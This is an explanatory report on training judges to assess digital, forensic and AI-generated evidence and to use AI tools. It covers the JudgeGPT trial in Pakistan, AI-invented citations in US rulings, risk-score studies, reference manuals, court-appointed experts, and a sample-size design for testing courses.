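Researchers have asked judges for their views on digital evidence more often than they have tested how well judges evaluate it. In 2010 Gary Kessler, a specialist in digital forensics, completed one of the first American studies of judges' awareness of such evidence, using a survey and interviews. The judges knew that digital evidence is easy to alter, thought it was the lawyers' job to challenge it, and wanted more training. Judges who knew less about technology seemed to be more wary of digital evidence, so wariness is a poor sign of skill in evaluating it.

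The 2026 survey on deepfakes measured judges' experience and opinions, which are weak evidence of whether they can recognise a badly validated program. Another recent survey asked 112 federal judges about AI in their work, and 45.5% said that AI training had not been provided, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. No study appears to have given judges sound and unsound digital evidence and compared their rulings, as Kovera and McAuliff did with psychological research.

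Judges have ample guidance on digital and AI-generated evidence. In a 2023 guide, the Federal Judicial Center tells judges that an AI system's accuracy depends on the quality and volume of its data, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The National Center for State Courts has published separate bench cards (short lists of questions for a judge to use during a case) for acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a report that calls for new training for judges and jurors on video evidence.

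No published study appears to have tested whether judges who use these materials rule better. Bench cards would be particularly easy to test. Researchers could give a card to half of a group of judges, have all of them rule on the same cases, some with a genuine recording and some with a fake, and compare the rulings. An advantage of a card over a lecture is that the judge can have it on the desk when a lawyer raises the issue three years later. But a judge can ask every question on a card and still miss a bad answer, like someone who asks about an error rate and accepts "zero".

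Exercises built around a whole case might help with that. *Deepfakes in Court* works through an invented lawsuit in which a presidential candidate asks a court to stop her opponent from circulating disinformation shortly before an election. The case includes both the risk of treating fabricated evidence as genuine and the reverse. The judge would also have to rule within days, a realistic difficulty that a quiz would leave out.

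### Which earlier findings apply to AI evidence

The research on probability applies almost unchanged to digital and AI-generated evidence. DNA-mixture programs produce likelihood ratios, so a judge who commits the prosecutor's fallacy with a laboratory's report will commit it with the software's output. Natural frequencies should also help judges interpret facial recognition matches. If a program searches a million photographs and wrongly matches one face in 100,000, the judge can expect about 10 false matches, even if the culprit's photograph is not among those searched.

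The experiments on research methods probably apply here as well. Asking whether a program's tests resemble the case is much like asking whether a study had a proper control group, and judges who overlook a missing control group may well overlook unsuitable tests too. The Dutch findings about reliance on a laboratory's reputation suggest that a well-known software company could have a similar influence. Nobody has tested either prediction with AI evidence.

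Judges have even less reason to be confident in cross-examination when evidence comes from a program than when it comes from a human expert. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a program, and the officer who ran it may have nothing useful to say. Poorly funded defendants will also struggle to find experts who can examine the program. Judges will therefore have to ask more of the questions themselves, which they rarely did in the older studies.

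Findings about how long training lasts may not apply to digital and AI-generated evidence, because the material taught can go out of date. People who learned to convert probabilities into counts could still do it five weeks later, and that method will stay correct. But a lesson on the flaws in AI-generated faces could be out of date within months, even if judges remember it well. Rulings on software also go out of date faster than rulings on most scientific methods, because a company can change its program after a court has approved it. A judge therefore needs to ask which version the earlier court considered and what has changed since.

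## Training judges to use AI in their own work

Judges also use AI to look up law, summarise files and draft rulings. Researchers tested training for this kind of use in a large randomised trial in Pakistan. Judges who learned to use an AI assistant called JudgeGPT used it far more than judges who received it with only a general course on technology and law, and they used it for somewhat safer tasks. The evidence that their courts then resolved more cases is much weaker, and nobody measured whether the trained judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

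### An assistant for Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.9 million cases pending in 2024. To help with this workload, Ash and colleagues worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes and passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model. The judge can read those extracts by opening the footnotes in the answer. Giving the model these extracts makes it less likely to invent cases, but it can still misread the rulings it receives.

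The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT for judicial tasks | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| General course with the tool | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| General course only | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

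The first group is so large because the judicial academy wanted more judges to have the targeted training. That course had six 90-minute online sessions over three weeks, in the evening after court, with assignments and a final project. Elliott Ash, who also co-wrote the study of Manne's economics course, gave the lectures. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They saw examples of good and bad answers, learned that the model can invent citations, and repeatedly checked its output against the original sources.

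The course recommended using AI for editing and summarising, as useful, low-risk tasks, and warned against asking it open legal questions that are not tied to a particular statute or precedent. A judge can see at once whether the tool has corrected a draft's grammar properly, but may have to research a whole legal question again to check its answer.

The general course also had six lectures on subjects such as legal research tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT. Comparing the two groups that had the tool therefore shows what the targeted training added.

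### More use, and somewhat safer use

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts. Judges who had the tool and took the general course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25 prompts. These totals exaggerate the effect of the training, because four-fifths of the first group started five to eleven months earlier and so had more time to use the tool. The targeted course also set homework that required AI.

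It is fairer to compare the judges 40 weeks after each one started. By then, those with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts in the other group. The gap kept widening long after the three-week course ended, so homework can't explain all of it.

The effect on judges' overall use of AI is less certain. Before the trial, about a quarter of judges were familiar with chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the follow-up survey, 55% of those without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, presumably through commercial products. Targeted training with JudgeGPT raised that share by 13 percentage points and the general course with JudgeGPT raised it by about 5, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

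The survey results cover about 73% of the judges with targeted training but only 53% and 58% of the other two groups. If keen AI users were more likely to reply, the comparison could be misleading. Ash and colleagues tested how much this could affect the result and still found a positive effect of targeted training, though it could be as small as 2 points.

The cleanest comparison is among the 580 judges who started in February 2025. Frequent use of AI was 8 points higher with targeted training and 7 points higher with the general course and the tool, but both differences could be due to chance. The effect was much larger, at 21 points, among judges who started in March 2024. They may have been keener from the start, although the researchers found the intakes similar on the characteristics they measured.

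Use of JudgeGPT has since fallen. In March 2025, 692 people used it, about half of those with accounts. By May 2026, 234 of 1,531 account holders did. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, which would mean losing JudgeGPT's footnotes and its searchable collection of Pakistani law. A course tied to one product can lose much of its value when judges switch to another, unless they keep checking sources.

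The researchers used an AI model to classify the judges' conversations with the tool. Compared with the general course, targeted training increased editing and summarising and reduced open legal questions. But open questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations, compared with 17% for editing and 4% for summarising. More than three-quarters of the judges in these figures had been assigned to the targeted training, so many of them evidently kept asking open legal questions even though the course had warned against it.

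In about 18% of conversations, judges handed the AI a substantial part of the judging, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The judge may have ignored the answer or used it only as a second opinion. The researchers analysed what judges typed but do not report how often judges opened the footnotes or noticed a false statement. This is a serious gap because checking sources was the main safeguard the course taught.

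### Whether courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, and the figures available to the researchers ended in December 2024. They therefore used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing districts by the share of judges assigned to the first targeted course, in March 2024. The researchers estimate that courts in a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges did not report working longer hours.

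The judges in the March 2024 course received both the training and the tool, so this estimate can't separate the two effects. The groups that took the general course started in February 2025, after the case records end.

The estimate also depends on how many judges enrolled in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, 10 judges enrol and the lottery puts 5 of them in the first course. In the other, 2 enrol and 1 gets in. This means 25% of judges are trained in the first district and 5% in the second. The lottery selected half of the volunteers in both, so the difference comes entirely from enrolment. A district with many volunteers may have had an energetic senior judge or other reforms under way.

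Comparing only districts where a similar share of judges had enrolled would deal with much of this problem. Ash and colleagues instead report that districts with more and fewer trained judges looked similar and followed similar trends before the course. These similarities are reassuring about earlier years, but they do not rule out other changes that began in 2024.

The number of cases resolved nationally rose by 50% in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and criminal cases rose by 82%. Two years earlier the total had fallen by more than half. Changes that large probably reflect how courts recorded or cleared cases as well as how fast judges worked. If the rise was concentrated in districts where many judges had enrolled, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT and the course would wrongly include it.

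The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved about 462 extra cases a year, an increase of a third over the average judge's previous total. Yet the average judge had sent only a little over 200 prompts in the first 40 weeks, which works out to roughly two extra cases for every prompt. A judge can reuse a good template many times, but it is hard to believe that the tool explains the whole increase.

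There may also be an error in the data. The share of trained judges cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary table gives an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The mistake may be confined to that table. If the same values went into the analysis, a few extreme districts could have produced the result, especially since one district resolved 682,933 cases in a single year, 23 times the average. The effect stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region. It also stayed positive when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though in the fullest version of that analysis it was significant only at the 10% level.

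When Ash and colleagues updated the trial's registration in May 2024, they listed case resolution as a secondary outcome, to be studied if the records became available. It is now the headline result. The paper also estimates that every dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves $38.50 in judges' salaries. That figure depends on the 6.3% estimate for case resolution and excludes the cost of developing the tool and supporting its users. Funders would do better to use the 6.3% estimate to justify another trial than to budget for savings.

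### Whether the rulings were any good

Courts could resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, which might lead to more appeals. Appeals did not rise in districts with more trained judges, and may have fallen slightly from an average of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. But the figures exclude any appeals filed in 2025 against decisions made late in 2024. We also don't know how often higher courts reversed the trained judges' decisions, and finding out may take years.

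The researchers also compared opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. They used an OpenAI model to pick the better opinion in each pair, based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without the tool. One of the paper's statistical tests suggests that the difference could be due to chance.

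Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The model is therefore about as reliable as a second lawyer, but this mainly shows how much lawyers disagree about quality. Opinions by judges with the tool also contained more AI-written text, and both the model and the lawyers may have favored them because that text was polished.

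The analysis covers only 259 judges, who submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course. The judicial academy was originally supposed to supply a random sample, which would have prevented judges from choosing their best work. According to the paper's ethics appendix, the tool may reduce the quality of opinions if judges receive no targeted training. The results do not show such a decline, but the group without targeted training was too small to rule one out.

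None of these measures shows whether a ruling was correct or whether the cited cases supported it. The trial also did not measure how judges screened experts, DNA results or recordings. Judges who save time on drafting might use it to read an expert's report more closely or to move on to the next case.

### False citations in judges' own rulings

In July 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw or replace rulings that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained false quotations and misdescribed precedents. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

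Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. Neals said a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both cases, the court released the draft before the usual checks.

A third error appeared in an order that one side's lawyer drafted in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The order relied on cases that did not exist, and the trial judge signed it. An appeal court noticed the error and threw out the order in June 2025.

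The three examples were found only because someone checked, so they don't show how common such errors are. They do show that training only judges would miss part of the problem. The JudgeGPT course taught judges to check the answers to their own questions, but Neals and Wingate needed a way to catch errors in other people's work, even when they didn't know AI was involved.

### What happened when judges received risk scores

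Many American judges have long used a simpler kind of algorithm, the risk score, when setting bail or passing sentence. A risk score is a statistical prediction of, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime. Research on these scores covers several years of use, which is still rare for research on chatbots.

The Intercept (2020) describes a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson of what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. An evaluation that ended after a few months would have missed this decline.

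Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders with scores just above and below the cut-off for a recommendation of an alternative to prison or jail. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, so the recommendation itself must have influenced judges.

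Judges still followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of prison or jail, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. Overall imprisonment of non-violent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for some offset longer sentences for others. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety.

The judges were not necessarily wrong to depart from the scores. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm rated them as high-risk, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of imprisonment for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, rather than the actual 4. Even a good score explained very little of the variation in who reoffended. How often judges follow an algorithm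 is therefore as poor a measure of their skill as how often they exclude experts.

Some departures from the scores are harder to defend. Judges can understand a score and still apply it unevenly. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones.

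Judges may also use a risk score to justify a decision they already prefer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges selectively citing scores to support punitive pretrial decisions. *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of risk assessment varies widely and their attitudes to it are divided. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky and Virginia and conclude that the effects of risk assessment tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

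None of these studies tested whether training changes how judges use the scores. They suggest, though, that a course on AI should teach judges how to read an algorithm's scores and when to disregard them, and that an evaluator should check whether judges treat similar defendants differently. The decline in use may mean that judges slipped back into old habits, or that they learned the scores added little to what they already knew.

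### Teaching officials to favour AI, or to fear it

A course can change how people feel about AI without making them better at using it. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to direct more money to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned material promoting activism for fairness in AI, which reduced both. Citizens rated the efforts of AI-trained officials more highly, particularly in land disputes, and the fairness material lowered those ratings.

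*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a registration apparently for the same experiment, describes a two-day event for 300 deputy ministers. One group would learn about the benefits of AI for policy, another would learn about its dangers, and a third would receive no training.

These results are impressive for such a short course because they include spending decisions as well as opinions. But spending more on digitisation is not necessarily a better use of money. The officials seem to have moved towards whatever the material promoted, much as judges did after Manne's economics course. A judge who hears mostly about productivity may trust a chatbot too much. One who hears mostly about cases that chatbots invented may refuse to use one even to correct grammar, and neither judge has learned to tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

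In the JudgeGPT trial, judges who received the tool supported using AI in their work more than judges who did not, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The increase was the same with targeted training as with the general course, so greater support for AI is not evidence that judges have learned to use it well.

### What courts now require

Official guidance on judges' use of AI mostly agrees with what the JudgeGPT course taught. According to Ash and colleagues, Pakistan's Supreme Court warned in 2024 that judges who use JudgeGPT must verify the references it gives and keep decisions under human oversight. In a 2025 report to the United Nations, Margaret Satterthwaite, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, called for judges to be trained in AI and to remain responsible for its use in their work.

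The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and updated it in 2025. Judges there are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The guidance lists summarising text as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using chatbots to find new information that a judge can't verify independently. In the United States, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025. It recommends that users independently check everything AI produces, and warns against delegating decisions to AI.

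The European Union has gone further by passing the AI Act of 2024, which classifies as high-risk systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. This brings duties such as human oversight, and would probably cover a tool like JudgeGPT. From February 2025, the Act as adopted also required organisations that use AI to ensure their staff understand it well enough. The European Commission proposed weakening that duty in November 2025, so anyone planning a course in the EU needs to check the current text.

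Training has lagged behind the use of AI in courts. In a survey that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published in 2024, 44% of judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. UNESCO has since published guidelines for courts.

No published study seems to have tested whether judges who receive such guidance check more citations or make fewer mistakes. Neals told Senator Grassley that the intern had used ChatGPT even though his chambers already prohibited generative AI for legal research.

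## How to design a training programme and test it

A judicial academy has to decide which rulings it wants a course to improve before it picks topics or teachers. It also has to ask whether a checklist, a reference book or an expert who works for the court would be a better use of the money than teaching. Little of the evidence on any of these options comes from experiments with judges. An academy can produce better evidence by using a lottery to decide which judges take the course first, then having all the judges rule on the same sound and unsound exhibits.

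### Choosing the ruling to improve

A training programme needs to target a specific decision, such as whether to admit a facial recognition match when the officer who ran the search cannot say how often the software is wrong. An aim like "better use of scientific evidence" is too vague to teach or test.

A course should train judges for a decision they face fairly often, or they will forget the lesson before they can use it. Few federal judges have faced a claim that a recording was a deepfake, while forensic evidence comes up much more often. Judges also need to be free to change how they rule, so a decision that binding precedent already settles is a poor choice. Finally, specialists must agree on the right answer in most cases, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the course worked.

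The academy should then check whether judges get the decision wrong, by asking a sample of them to rule on sound and unsound exhibits. If they already admit 90% of the sound exhibits and only 20% of the unsound ones, the money would do more good elsewhere.

### General principles or one task

A course on general principles could help judges screen every kind of evidence, if they apply what they learn. Support for that is limited. The trained judges in the Florida experiment were more critical of only one of the three flaws, and Manne's economics course did not increase judges' use of statistical terms.

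Practice on a particular task did better in the JudgeGPT trial, but that trial measured use of a tool, not how judges screen evidence. A course that drills one task may also leave judges unprepared for new kinds of evidence.

A sensible compromise is to teach one general question through several tasks: has anyone tested this method on cases like this one, and how often was it wrong? Judges could ask it about a DNA result, a firearms comparison and a facial recognition match in the same afternoon. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that teachers should show, step by step, how each flaw weakens the conclusion. At least half of the practice exhibits should be sound, because judges who see only bad evidence may learn to exclude everything.

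### Length and refreshers

No trial appears to have compared a short course with a long one for judges, so an academy has to borrow from other professions.

Medicine has the most evidence on training professionals. A Cochrane review of trials (Forsetlund and colleagues, 2021) estimated that educational meetings for health professionals raised compliance with recommended practice by about 7 percentage points. Judges usually get less feedback on their decisions than doctors do, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bigger effect on them.

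How long a skill lasts depends partly on what the course taught, as the two probability tutorials showed. Studies of resuscitation training repeatedly find that skills decline within months. An academy should therefore plan a refresher from the start, and could assign it by a second lottery to test whether it helps.

The timing of training may matter as much as its length. For its *Landscape Review of Forensic Science Training for Officers of the Court*, NIST, the US standards agency, interviewed judges, lawyers, law professors, laboratory managers and scientists. Judges and lawyers wanted to learn about a forensic discipline when they had a case that involved it. NIST recommends online training that they can take at any time, but adds that people also value meeting the teacher in person. Almost all the Oklahoma judges in Eckerd's survey wanted resources that were easier to access.

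On-demand training relies on judges noticing a problem before they look for help, a weakness that these preferences do not reflect. A judge who finds a report convincing will not open a lesson on its flaws. A short course for all judges could teach them to recognise when they need help, and an online lesson could then cover the discipline in the case before them.

### Who teaches and who pays

NIST recommends pairing a scientist with a lawyer to write and teach each course. Working alone, a scientist may explain how a DNA program works without saying what the judge has to decide, and a lawyer may get the science wrong. For courses on criminal evidence, it would be wise to have both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer check the examples.

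Corporate donors funded Manne's institute, which gave critics a reason to distrust it regardless of what it taught. The same dispute has arisen again with the politics reversed. In September 2026, staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report on their investigation of the Climate Judiciary Project, through which the Environmental Law Institute teaches judges about climate science. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) treats the report as proof of hidden advocacy, though the project's supporters would describe its work as education. Pielke has long criticised how scientific bodies present climate research.

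Public money is the safest source of funding for a course that could affect who wins cases. An academy that needs donors can at least choose the teachers itself, publish all the materials and its donors' names, and refuse money from anyone with a case before the judges on the course. These steps let outsiders look for bias but do not prevent it.

### Checklists

A checklist, such as the bench cards that already exist for AI evidence, costs much less than a course.

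Good early results may not be repeated when a programme is adopted more widely, as happened with surgical checklists. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, they found no significant fall in deaths. The first study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of its result. Staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

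Judges could do the same with a card that only lists questions. A more useful card would also describe bad answers, such as an error rate measured on photographs much clearer than the one in the case.

### The US manual and its climate chapter

American judges already have a reference book, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which added guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and artificial intelligence. The Federal Judicial Center gives printed copies to federal judges. According to Schachtman Law's *A New Year, A New Reference Manual*, a blog post by a lawyer who reviewed one chapter, the manual is more than 1,600 pages long and its publication slipped from 2023 to the end of 2025.

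The manual is useful to judges who consult it. Nancy Gertner, the judge in *United States v. Green*, said in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) that she had used it to supplement, and "sometimes to supplant", what the lawyers told her. But the previous edition dates from 2011, and the manual is updated far too rarely to give advice about particular AI products. The new guide's explanation of how National Academies experts classify machine learning systems should last longer. A committee assessed the manual in National Academies' *Evaluation of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2009), before the last two editions came out.

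The new edition also contained a 90-page chapter on climate science, which stayed in the judiciary's version for about five weeks. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter as "advocacy-based". On 6 February the centre's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in a one-sentence letter that the centre had omitted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

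The National Academies, which had produced the manual with the centre, kept the chapter on their website until August. The National Academy of Sciences then removed it pending an independent review of how it had come about, and said that the review did not concern the validity of climate science (*NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026). Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026) reports that President Trump had threatened the National Academies' funding before the review was announced.

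Critics object mainly to the chapter's writers, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who both have ties to Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Pielke writes that more than 40% of the text on linking extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 article led by the Sabin Center's director. He adds that the director works with a law firm that represents cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Goldberg and Appel (2026), whose own law firm is known for defending companies, argue that people tied to plaintiffs' lawyers had co-opted parts of the manual.

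Mogensen, in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, reports the authors' reply that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter and that it had met "the same rigorous standards as every other chapter". Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, also note that 22 of the attorneys general had urged Congress to investigate the Federal Judicial Center and potentially cut its funding.

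The attorneys general also complained that the authors had ignored scientists who doubt the consensus. But a reference book should describe what the evidence supports and need not give every view equal space. The objection about authorship is stronger, because judges will rely on a manual only if lawyers on both sides can accept it as neutral, and peer review does not replace disclosure of the authors' links to litigation. However, neither Rosenberg's letter nor the academy's statement identified an error in the chapter, so a judge who had already read it could not tell what to disregard.

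An academy that writes its own materials can prepare for such a dispute. It can publish the authors' ties to litigation, invite lawyers from both sides to comment on drafts, and set up a procedure for correcting individual passages so that it doesn't have to either defend or delete a whole chapter.

### The Royal Society's primers

UK courts use shorter guides, called primers. The judiciary, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh launched the first two in November 2017, according to the Royal Society's *Courtroom science primers launched today* (2017). One covered DNA and the other covered gait analysis (identifying people on CCTV by how they walk). The Royal Society's *Science and the law* explains that leading scientists write the primers, scientists and legal practitioners review them, and the councils of both societies approve them.

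The Royal Society's primer *Forensic DNA Analysis*, now in its second edition, covers several points that judges find hard, including likelihood ratios, error rates and how DNA can move from one place to another. Revising one primer is much easier than reissuing a 1,600-page book, and a dispute about one primer need not damage the others. The British format of separate primers therefore looks better for fast-changing subjects such as AI-generated video.

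A judge who has read a primer must still apply its general advice to a particular report, and judges in the experiments failed at that step. No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges who have the manual or a primer rule better than judges who have neither. An academy could test a primer cheaply by sending it to half of the judges waiting for its course.

### Experts and advisers who work for the court

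Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed 431 federal trial judges. Only 20% had appointed one, and about half of those had done so only once. However, 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought such experts could help in some cases.

Results for state judges were similar two decades later. Jurs (2012), in *Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts*, surveyed 118 judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, and 22% had appointed an expert. When asked why judges so rarely appoint experts, 77% chose concern about interfering with the adversarial system, in which the parties gather the evidence. Cost was not a listed answer, but 17 judges wrote it in. Only 31% cited unfamiliarity with the procedure, so a lecture on Rule 706 would probably not change much.

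When judges do appoint an expert, the outcome is nearly always consistent with the expert's advice. Cecil and Willging asked about the outcome in 58 cases, and only two departed from the expert's guidance. Many judges added that the expert was not the only or even the main influence. This agreement suggests that experts influence judges, but it does not show that the experts are right. If the expert is wrong, the court will probably be wrong too. Appointing an expert also means that the judge has to choose the right person instead of evaluating the evidence, and judges often found their experts through personal and professional contacts.

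Steiner-Dillon (2019) argues in *Epistemic Exceptionalism* that judges overrate their own technical competence and so do not see when they need help. He would change the rules to make appointing experts the norm. His diagnosis fits the Dutch judges who felt confident but missed the prosecutor's fallacy, but his remedy would be expensive in routine cases. Teaching judges to recognise difficult disputes early would be cheaper, and it could help because Cecil and Willging found that judges often did not see the need for an expert until just before trial.

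Courts can also use technical advisers. In England and Wales, a judge can appoint an assessor with specialist knowledge, whom the parties cannot cross-examine. Dutch courts have their own forensic advisers. One adviser can help many judges, which spreads the cost. But an adviser's mistake may go unnoticed if the parties never see the advice. Courts would reduce that risk by putting the advice in writing and letting both sides answer it. Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether judges rule better with an adviser.

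For rare and highly technical disputes, such as one over the design of DNA software, an outside expert or adviser is probably a better use of money than a course. Teaching makes more sense for flaws that recur in ordinary cases, where no court would pay for an expert. Judges can also question the parties' experts themselves, which costs nothing, and 58% of those in Jurs's survey had done so.

### A trial that an academy could run

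Suppose an academy has designed a three-day course on identification evidence that comes from software, and about 300 judges apply. It can train half now and the rest in eight months, using a lottery to choose who goes first.

Ash and colleagues' plan for the JudgeGPT trial is a useful model. In February 2024 they divided 980 judges by lottery, 488 to start training at once and 492 to wait. They ran the lottery separately within groups of judges of similar age from the same province, so that the two halves would be similar in age and region. Another 205 judges then asked to join. Adding them to the waiting group would have spoiled the comparison, because no lottery had put them there. The researchers therefore combined the newcomers with the waiting judges and planned a second lottery, which would keep 348 judges untrained until November.

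The later paper on the trial, however, reports that 492 judges started in September 2024 and 218 in February 2025, so the academy does not seem to have followed the revised plan. Anyone running such a trial should agree on the dates in writing before the first lottery, and close applications when that lottery takes place.

| When | Judges who go first | Judges who wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Rule on exhibit set A | Rule on exhibit set A |
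| Month 1 | Take the course | Continue as usual |
| Straight after the course | Rule on set B | Rule on set B |
| Six months after the course | Rule on set C | Rule on set C |
| Month 8 | Continue as usual | Take the course |

Both groups see the same set at the same time, so the comparison is fair even if one set is harder than another. Set A measures what judges knew before the course, and adjusting for those results usually reduces the number of judges a trial needs.

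Each set contains eight cases, and each case has a sound and an unsound version that are otherwise identical. A judge sees only one version of each case, four sound and four unsound, and the lottery determines which.

| Exhibit | Sound version | Unsound version |
|---|---|---|
| DNA result from software | The laboratory tested the program on mixtures like this one | The laboratory tested it only on mixtures from fewer people |
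| Facial recognition match | The tests used equally poor photographs | The tests used clear passport photographs |
| Shoe-print report | The expert reports a likelihood ratio | The expert turns the ratio into the probability that the suspect left the print |
| Video of a threat | The person who filmed it still has the original file | AI generated the video, and the file's dates contradict the account of who filmed it |

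A panel of scientists and experienced judges should agree on the right ruling for each version before the trial and drop any exhibit they disagree on. US federal law may require a judge to admit a video that the judge doubts, so for videos the academy could ask judges to decide as if they were sitting without a jury and to say whether they would rely on the video.

The judges should also give their reasons, say how confident they are, and write down any question they would ask the expert. They should be able to admit testimony with limits, as judges often do with firearms examiners. The researchers need to decide in advance which limits count as a correct response to each flaw.

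The academy could place each exhibit in a longer case file that also raises ordinary legal issues, so that the flaws are as easy to miss as they are in court.

Leaving half of the judges untrained during the test is defensible, although some people will object that these judges decide cases that could send someone to prison. The academy probably cannot train everyone at once anyway, and no one yet knows whether the course helps. It could make judges rule worse by leading them to reject sound evidence.

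### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose untrained judges admit 60% of unsound exhibits and the academy hopes that the course will reduce this to 45%. If each judge rules on one unsound exhibit, the number of judges needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 judges per group.

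The academy needs fewer judges if each one rules on several exhibits. Four rulings by one judge are less informative than four rulings by different judges, however, because a lenient judge tends to be lenient every time. The within-judge correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if a judge's ruling on one exhibit says nothing about the next, and 1 if the judge always rules the same way. With m unsound exhibits each, the number becomes:

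judges per group = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

With four exhibits and a correlation of 0.2, this is 170 × 1.6 ÷ 4, or 68 judges per group. The table gives the number of judges per group, rounded up, for other values.

| Unsound exhibits per judge | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 56 | 68 | 94 |
| 8 | 37 | 51 | 81 |

The correlation is not known in advance, but set A will provide an estimate. At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the exhibits from four to eight reduces the number of judges needed by only 17 per group, and it doubles the work for the remaining judges.

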